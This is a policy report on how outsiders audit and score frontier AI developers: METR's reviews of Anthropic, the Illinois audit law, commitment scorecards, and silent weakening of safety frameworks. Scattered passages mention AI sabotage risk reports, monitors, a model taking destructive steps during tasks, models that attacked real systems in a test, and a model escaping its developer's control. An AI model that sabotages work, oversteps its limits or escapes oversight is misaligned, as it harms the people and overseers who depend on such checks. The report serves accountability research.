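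An outside standard of 100 hours per model would reverse both verdicts, but whoever sets it has to know that 100 is a sensible number. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support either. Companies don't make standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could confirm or refute, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on it. An official standard written now might reward the same kind of training.

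This argument is weaker for ordinary controls. Auditors can check whether a monitor raised an alarm or whether a company encrypted its model's weights without a theory of loss of control. Standard-setters could start with these checks and leave the harder claims until researchers know how to test them.

For those harder claims, an expert can instead examine whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion. METR did so when it rejected Anthropic's argument of February 2026 that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the lack of detail in its questions and their framing. A review like this requires no agreed standard, but it relies heavily on the reviewer's judgement and the company's honesty. METR's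 *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined an earlier claim that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was very low. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer that tried to game the review.

### What accountants learned about independence

Investors rely on audits of a publicly traded company's books, but the company pays the auditor, who may lose the client by being too strict. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in 2001 after hiding large debts. The year before, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work, including consulting, so Andersen stood to lose more than its audit fee if it upset Enron's managers.

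Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and makes the partner in charge hand over the client after five years. A committee of the company's board, rather than management, hires and pays the auditor. The Act also created a public oversight board that registers audit firms, inspects their work and disciplines them.

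Most of these rules would carry over to AI. In one of Desai's examples, a firm that helped design a monitor should not audit it later. A developer's board committee could hire the auditor, so that the executive who wants to release a model does not choose who checks it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out similar conditions: evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

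METR avoids the problem of fees by running on donations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would still fail the independence test for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI laboratories. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest.

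A rule as strict as the accountants' might leave few people able to do the work, because the field is small and many of its experts know each other. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives them. Better conflict-of-interest rules would not prevent that withdrawal, because METR works at Anthropic's invitation, whereas the law requires listed companies to have an audit.

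The comparison with financial auditing fails in other ways too. Accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, while Cotra finds nothing comparable for the risk of losing control of a model. An accountant can ask a bank to confirm a company's balance, but nearly all the evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company that built it. A large audit firm has hundreds of clients and can withstand losing one, but an evaluator of frontier models has perhaps six potential clients, so a quarrel with one means losing a large part of its market.

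Investors don't see an accountant's working papers either. They can tolerate this because inspectors from the oversight board can read the papers and punish careless work. Nobody has that power over evaluators of frontier AI, so it matters more how much of the evidence the public can see.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of AI research acceleration at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows what an outsider can learn with unusually good access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. METR devoted the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, which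 it used mostly to analyse the data.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains. METR did not ask for or receive a chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on records and on what staff told it. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computation between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

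METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before applied only to well-specified tasks. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR made other reasonable choices in its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, it was 1.4. Based on the benchmark figures alone, then, progress may have barely accelerated. Most of the team settled on a factor of about two, partly because of evidence that readers cannot see.

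METR was more tentative about the cause. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run.

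The access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private views. The public report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outsider with only the public report could not have made that correction. Bot Mutiny also reports that an outside review of OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps in coverage, some of which OpenAI says it has since closed.

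### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. Most of the key evidence is missing, including intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more hardware), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether a finding depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

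There is a good case for the cuts. A detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would also help rivals speed up theirs, which could increase the risk that METR was studying. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, made this argument and added that the details were commercially sensitive, but he conceded that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. If Anthropic had had no right to make cuts, it would probably have shown METR much less. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all.

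Because evidence is hidden, readers cannot check the central conclusion. METR wrote that they have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers might have read it differently. Cotra warned in an essay published before the assessment that a field cannot develop safety standards from judgements that nobody else can examine. Readers also can't tell which redactions protect the public and which protect Anthropic's business. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives any evaluator a reason to soften its criticism.

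McCandlish's argument justifies keeping the details from rivals, but not from every public official. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. For transparency reports, Khan suggests filing a complete copy confidentially with a regulator. The same approach here would be simpler than a subpoena and would give frontier AI something like the inspectors who read accountants' working papers. The regulator would need secure storage and staff who could understand the material.

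### Illinois from 2028

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the most detailed account of it. The Illinois audit terms differ from METR's in almost every respect.

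| Term | METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How fast are the models improving, and how much of that is due to AI? | Has the developer substantially complied with the law? |
| Standard | METR's own methods | The law, including the duty to follow the developer's own framework |
| Access | Broad, but Anthropic could refuse requests | All materials reasonably necessary |
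| Confidence | A central estimate with a wide range | A certified judgement of "substantial" compliance |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of models | A fee from the developer that cannot depend on the result |
| Readers | The public, without most of the key evidence | The public and the state, with redactions |
| After a bad finding | Nothing required | An explanation of each material deviation and recommendations; the Attorney General can sue over a breach |

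The auditor gains a legal right of access but has to work under the developer's security rules. These may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The rules are sensible precautions against theft, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

Law firms disagree about the scope of the audit. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), it covers only the section of the law on safety frameworks, while Latham & Watkins describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. On the narrower reading, an auditor might not examine whether the company reported its critical safety incidents. On either reading, much of the audit still has the weakness of checking the developer against a framework it wrote itself. The auditor must also assess the developer's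 internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework, which could reveal, for example, that a risk officer cannot delay a release.

The state sees less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward, but DLA Piper finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to it. Illinois could let officials inspect the full report at the developer's office.

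Audit reports carry the same legal risk as candid incident reports. Cooley (2026), a law firm that advises companies on such audits, warns that regulators and plaintiffs may use the findings. Developers therefore have a reason to press auditors for mild wording, even though they can't tie the auditor's fee to the result.

### Who decides who may audit?

Under the Illinois law, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring experts in the safety of frontier models. The developer chooses the auditor, so it is the first to judge whether a candidate qualifies. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) adds that the audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Those standards come from accounting and cover how an auditor gathers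 and records evidence, but they don't set a limit on how many deletions a monitor may miss.

Few firms will meet the conditions at first. According to Latham & Watkins, traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the independence the law requires. A mixed team could have both kinds of expertise, but a small safety organisation might then depend on fees from the audit firm that hires it.

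A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which large developers would hire to perform audits. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. A licensing body could threaten to withdraw the licence of a firm that approved a bad monitor, which no client can credibly do. But it would first have to decide what a competent audit consists of. If it licensed firms before anyone knew, the licence would make weak audits look authoritative.

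Khan raises the alternative of having the government do the assessments itself. There is no pool of certified assessors yet, and with only about five frontier laboratories to examine, a public team could be faster to set up and more independent than a private market. Companies would no longer choose their examiner. But the team would need expertise in frontier AI that the government mostly lacks, and an administration in a dispute with a developer might be tempted to influence the result.

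A weak federal scheme would not automatically replace the Illinois audits. The state lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires outside audits at least as rigorous as Illinois's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress could still override the state law directly.

Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the duty begins. Accord signatories that Illinois will cover could use their first audit under the Accord as the trial. They would have to give the auditor the access Illinois will require, and let the auditor stage failures as well as read about them.

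## Measuring whether companies keep their commitments

An auditor can ask a company for its records, but anyone without a contract or a legal right of access has to judge the company mainly by what it publishes. Several groups of researchers have scored AI companies this way. Some score what a company promised and others score what it appears to have done, which is how Anthropic could get 80% in one study and 34% in another.

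### Thirty questions from eight promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and help with problems such as climate change. The commitments didn't specify how much of any of this would be enough. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) still scored all 16 companies, using a method that would also work for most vague promises.

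1. They split each commitment into yes-or-no questions, or indicators, and took the wording of each from the original text. The eight commitments produced 30 indicators.
2. They decided what evidence would count. They accepted only what a company had itself published by 31 December 2024, and left out leaks and press reports. To show that it "empowered" its safety team, for example, a company had to identify the team and document that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.
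3. They searched company policies, technical reports and blog posts, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed.
4. Two people separately gave each company a 1 or a 0 on each indicator, with a source and a quotation. The whole group then settled the disagreements.
5. They published a reason for each of the 480 scores, so a company that disputes a zero can point to the document that should have earned it a 1.

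The commitment to protect model weights became three indicators.

| Words of the commitment | Question for the scorer | Companies that scored 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "storing and working with the weights in an appropriately secure environment" | Does the company describe how it secures its weights? | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| "establishing a robust insider threat detection program" | Does it have a programme to detect threats from its own staff? | Anthropic |
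| "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" | Does it restrict access to the staff who need it? | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

The companies scored eight of a possible 48 points, or 17%, the lowest average for any commitment. The paper also gives 23%, because one of its tables credits Palantir with all three points, although its text lists Palantir among the eleven companies with none. Anthropic missed the third point because its policy described tools for managing access without specifying that they covered the weights.

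The companies averaged 53% across all 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. A high score therefore doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. Every company, for example, earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which a company would do anyway to sell them.

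Small scoring choices also affect the results. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, so they could earn the four points for marking such content without doing anything. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. Excluding those points from both its score and the maximum would give it 20 out of 26, or 77%. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for outsiders have only two, so reporting counts three and a half times as much. If all eight commitments counted equally, the overall average would be 49%.

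The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. If each had given a 1 at random about 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half, so their agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect. They disagreed on about seven indicators per company, so OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic means very little, but its 21-point lead over Apple is far too large for such disagreements to explain.

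### What a zero can mean

A company can get a zero for breaking its promise, but also for doing the work and publishing nothing, or for describing the work too vaguely. Adobe tested its image generator internally and got a zero for internal red-teaming because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. Other zeros arose because the promise didn't suit the company. For example, some signatories had promised to protect model weights although they developed few models or none.

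Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they did. A company could have kept most of the others in full and still scored zero on them because it told nobody. It might have had a good reason to keep its weight security private, since a detailed description of the defences helps a thief.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but think it fair to score what is public, because the companies made their promises in public and decide what to publish. Giving them the benefit of the doubt would also reward silence. Scoring public information is a reasonable way to measure openness, but it groups companies that broke their word with those that kept quiet. A scorer could separate them by recording whether there is evidence that the company acted, evidence that it did not, or no evidence either way.

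A score of 1 is also limited evidence that a company kept its commitment. Anthropic earned its point for detecting insider threats because its own policy mentioned a programme to do so, but nobody outside the company had checked that the programme worked. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment included no guidance on weighing that work against the effect of encryption, so the scorers credited any constructive step that met their minimum standard.

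### Scoring the promises themselves

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, assessed what companies had promised rather than what they did. They read twelve companies' safety frameworks and did not consider the companies' other publications. They scored each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: finding risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing risks, and governance.

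Each criterion has a scale from 0% (the framework doesn't mention it) to 100% (exemplary). A commitment that says "we may consider" scores lower than one that says "we will". One criterion concerns how often a company tests its models. Anthropic scored 100% because it tied testing both to fixed intervals and to increases in computation. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for promising a test every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

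Anthropic came first overall with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, had 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. G42's third place calls for some caution because SaferAI had helped write its framework. The study predates the third version of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% is for a version Anthropic has since replaced.

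Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best promise any of the twelve had made on each criterion. Such a company would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise much more by adopting promises that others have already made, though promises written for different companies might not work well together.

The imaginary company still misses 46% because on many criteria even the best promise is weak. None of the twelve companies commits to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, a right that METR did not have when it assessed Anthropic. No company scored above 10% for setting a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreak attempts.

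### Is nuclear power a fair comparison?

The 65 criteria come from a scheme that adapts risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. A nuclear operator, for example, has to work out how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. The scores are so low largely because of this choice of benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. They accept that low scores may be natural in a young industry.

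One argument for judging AI companies by a benchmark from outside the industry is that frontier AI could cause catastrophes, some of them perhaps irreversible, so the industry can't count on learning from its accidents as aviation did. An outside benchmark also stays the same if every AI company lowers its standards together, whereas grades based on the industry average wouldn't reflect the decline.

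The argument against it is that some of the required methods may not exist yet. There is no accepted way to measure the risk of loss of control, so a company that made up a probability could score better than one that admitted it had none.

The results suggest that the benchmark is fairer for some criteria than for others. On governance, the best available promises together score 75%, while the median is 20%. Companies already know how to appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit, but most of their frameworks don't promise to do so. On deciding how much risk is acceptable, the best promises together score only 39%, which looks more like a shortage of methods. A low score is therefore a more serious criticism on governance than on acceptable risk.

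### Specific, adequate or kept

A promise can be specific but inadequate, and a company can break a promise that is both specific and adequate. OpenAI's framework sets a threshold for AI that improves AI, which is met when a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That is specific enough for someone with the right data to check. It is harder to say whether the threshold is low enough. Anthropic set its own at a doubling of the pace, but the two companies attach different responses to their thresholds, so comparing the numbers isn't enough to judge them. Nobody can know in advance whether OpenAI will act when it reaches the threshold.

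Stelling and colleagues mostly measure how specific companies' promises are and how much they cover, not whether companies keep them. They judge adequacy only in part, because a framework can score well for having thresholds even if those are too high to catch a dangerous model. Wang and colleagues look for signs that companies acted, but only in the companies' own publications. Because the promises are vaguely worded, the researchers had to decide for themselves what keeping one would mean.

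Four invented companies show where this leaves an outsider.

| Company | Promise in its framework | What happens | Likely framework score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Outsiders will attack every new model for 100 hours before release. | They spend 100 hours. | High |
| B | Outsiders will attack every new model for 100 hours before release. | They spend ten hours. | High |
| C | The company may consider outside testing. | Outsiders spend 100 hours on every model. | Low |
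| D | The company may consider outside testing. | Nobody outside tests anything. | Low |

Someone who reads the frameworks can separate A and B from C and D, but cannot tell A from B or C from D, and so cannot tell which two companies released well-tested models. If A and C publish their testers' reports, readers can distinguish them from the other two. If none of the four publishes a report, a scorer who requires proof of testing has to give them all a zero. Even A's success does not show that its testing was adequate, because the worst flaw might have taken 150 hours to find.

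For example, studies of how companies protect model weights give very different answers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds weight protection in eleven companies' policies, so nearly every company with a framework at least mentions it. Stelling and colleagues scored the security measures that the frameworks describe, and the results ranged from 0% for xAI and Naver to 74% for Amazon, which names its encryption standards. Wang and colleagues scored public evidence of action, and the average was only 17%. The three studies cover different sets of companies, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but companies clearly mention weight security far more often than they document it.

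Outsiders can more easily check whether a company kept a promise when the promise was to publish something. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues name six that had not done so, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). They also report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually contains test results, despite a commitment in its framework to share them. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) likewise describes companies' implementation of their frameworks as mixed.

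For other promises, Wang and colleagues recommend that the commitment itself require evidence. Companies could, for instance, publish a report after six months that lists what they did about each item and which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise. If the White House Accord had such a rule, the report would be due at the end of March 2027. Anthropic already keeps a public page that matches its commitments to its actions. The statements on such a page are still the company's own claims, but an auditor or journalist can test them.

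### Where companies stood in 2026

A newer rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger limits on advanced AI. It gathered public evidence and sent the companies a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0) in six areas, although not every expert graded every area.

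The table shows the overall results and three of the six areas. The December 2025 scores come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Overall grade, July | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
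| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The index comes closer to measuring companies' conduct than a study of their frameworks can. Its risk assessment grades depend on the tests companies ran on their current models, and its current harms grades include the models' results on outside safety benchmarks. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

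But the index's experts graded companies against general standards of good conduct rather than the companies' own promises, so a company could lose marks for something it never promised to do. For example, in July the Future of Life Institute added an indicator on military use. The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for rewriting earlier pledges to pause in weaker terms.

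Small score changes between editions mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C when its score dropped by 0.03 points, crossing the 2.3 boundary between the two grades. xAI and DeepSeek each fell by about half a point, but even those falls may not reflect conduct alone. The July edition had two new indicators and one new expert, and for the first time xAI did not return the survey. The experts also chose how much weight to give each indicator. Their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed.

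The grades also depend on the graders' standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. A less worried panel might have given higher grades for existential safety. The ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than the grades, since Anthropic and OpenAI also led the framework study and took the top two places in the study of the White House commitments, though with OpenAI first.

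Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their models' weights, because customers can add whatever safety controls they need. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model without asking permission, which no closed developer allows. But releasing weights doesn't account for Mistral's failure to publish a full safety framework within two years of Seoul.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful and that it cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights. Its evidence stops on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not cover the models that attacked real systems during the British test in July, the visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October, or anything companies have done under the Accord.

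## Changing an obligation after it has been made

A score describes a company's promises when they were scored, and the company can usually rewrite them later. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their safety frameworks, reports that in July 2026 Naver replaced the rule on test frequency that had earned it a score of 90% with criteria based on context, use case and impact.

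### Why obligations have to change

Some requirements turn out to be impractical. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required new evaluations every three months and a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in the model's scale. A year later the company found that this schedule left its teams too little time to improve the tests, and that no available method could establish the margin with confidence. It extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin.

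Thresholds can also be harder to apply than expected. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials could have helped, but they took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended.

Some revisions only clarify an obligation's wording. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that its policy's threshold for automated research referred to twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers (Anthropic, 2026, version history). The change made the obligation easier to check.

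A developer can also use this power to make an obligation meaningless. Suppose the developer in the hospital case has set a limit of five destructive steps in 500 tasks in its own framework, and its model takes seven. If the developer raises the limit to ten on Thursday and releases the model on Friday, neither action violates the framework. The original limit may have been too strict, but outsiders can judge that only if they know what changed, when and why.

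### Counting the changes that companies don't mention

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and anything the developers published about their revisions. Seven developers had issued more than one labelled version. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and recorded whether each one stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or was new.

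A change counts as material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how firmly the company is bound, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Replacing "we will" with "we may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength is not. Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. The answer could be yes, no or partly, where "partly" means that the account names the commitment or its general area but omits the direction or substance of the change.

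Let M be the number of material changes, P the number that the account partly identifies and S the number it does not identify at all. The silent revision rate has two versions:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

In an invented example, a revision makes ten material changes. The changelog describes four clearly, covers three with the line "we updated our security commitments", and omits three. The strict rate, which counts both the vague and the omitted changes, is (3 + 3) / 10, or 60%. The lenient rate, which counts only the omitted changes, is 3 / 10, or 30%.

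The real figures are close to these. Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 118 of the changes and only partly identified another 134. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only the omitted changes, is 30%. Microsoft, for example, changed its reviews from every six months to every twelve, but its changelog described this as "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework.

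Other changes altered the safeguards themselves. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, "e.g. 2x". The new version refers only to "historical rates", yet in its announcement the company described its capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had committed to giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. It later made this access discretionary and did not list the change among the twelve items in its changelog.

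The 64% figure excludes xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as unannounced would raise the strict rate to 71%. The 64% figure also excludes five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full, and it had only five material changes.

### Were most of the changes weakenings?

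Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. This count excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. Including them lowers the share to just under half. The lower figure is not necessarily fairer, because a new commitment may be trivial. However, the 75% figure does not show that the frameworks became 75% weaker, or even that each became weaker overall.

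Developers were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. By the strict measure, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings in their accounts, and the rate was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. By the lenient measure, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Developers therefore left out both kinds of change about equally often, but described weakenings more vaguely when they did mention them.

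The coding is the main reason for caution. A Claude model helped with the first pass, other Claude models did the reliability checks, and Zhu, who designed the study, settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. The models mostly agreed on which changes were material. But when they judged whether an account had identified a change fully, partly or not at all, two of them fell below the level of agreement with the final codes that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. The strict rate deserves more confidence than the lenient one because it moved only from 67% to 64% as Zhu rechecked disputed cases, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%.

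When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has measured other industries in the same way, so it is unclear whether AI developers are unusually bad at reporting changes. The rates are also not evidence that anyone meant to hide a change. Changelog writers may describe the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest.

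### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In October 2024 the company loosened this commitment. If the required safeguards weren't ready, its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. The company still promised to pause training if it lacked the required security. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 removed that promise too and required a delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors.

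Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. It could not tell clearly whether its models had crossed the thresholds, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. And some safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". The company could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but said this would defeat the policy's purpose.

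In place of the pause, Anthropic promised regular reports on risk, outside review of some of those reports, and a published roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments" and will grade its own progress towards them.

Critics replied that the promise should have withstood exactly this kind of competitive pressure. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member defended the new flexibility as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But a company binds itself in this way so that it can't change course when a promise becomes hard to keep. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every laboratory's safety commitments worthless. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic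 Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, Chris Painter of METR took the change as a sign that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for managing risk weren't keeping up.

Anthropic can answer that it always called the policy a living document, and that it changed the rules before reaching the levels it thought it couldn't manage. Changing the rules at that point is better than ignoring a pause that is already due, but it doesn't help anyone who relied on the promise, such as an employee who joined because of it.

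On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while using "safety branding", and says it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The signatories include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development.

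Anthropic discussed the change to the pause at length in public, but it made some of the other changes more quietly. Zhu counted 86 material changes in version 3.0, of which 56 were weakenings, four were strengthenings and 26 were new commitments. Anthropic's account ran to more than 14,000 words but did not fully identify 58 of the changes and did not mention 27 at all. One of the 27 was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic promises in the policy to record differences between versions in its changelog, but the entry for version 3.0 is two sentences and a link.

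Anthropic has since delayed a model, though it had no duty to. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that no particular incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress. This is good evidence that the company will sometimes accept a setback for safety, but it alone decides when this delay ends and whether to delay again.

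### When a competitor goes ahead

Several frameworks make a company's duties depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond competitors' models when deciding whether to release it.

The case for such clauses runs as follows:

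1. The public's safety depends on all the models available, not on one company's.
2. If a rival already offers the same dangerous ability without safeguards, an attacker will use the rival's model, so another company's safeguards prevent little harm.
3. Those safeguards still cost the careful company time and customers.
4. If careful companies fall behind, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.
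5. A careful company should therefore be free to relax its safeguards when a rival goes ahead without them.

The second step holds for only some harms. An attacker can choose the model with the weakest filter, but a model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous whatever other companies' models do. If three developers each run an independent 1% risk of such an escape in a year, the combined risk is about 3%, and any one of them can reduce it by improving its own safeguards.

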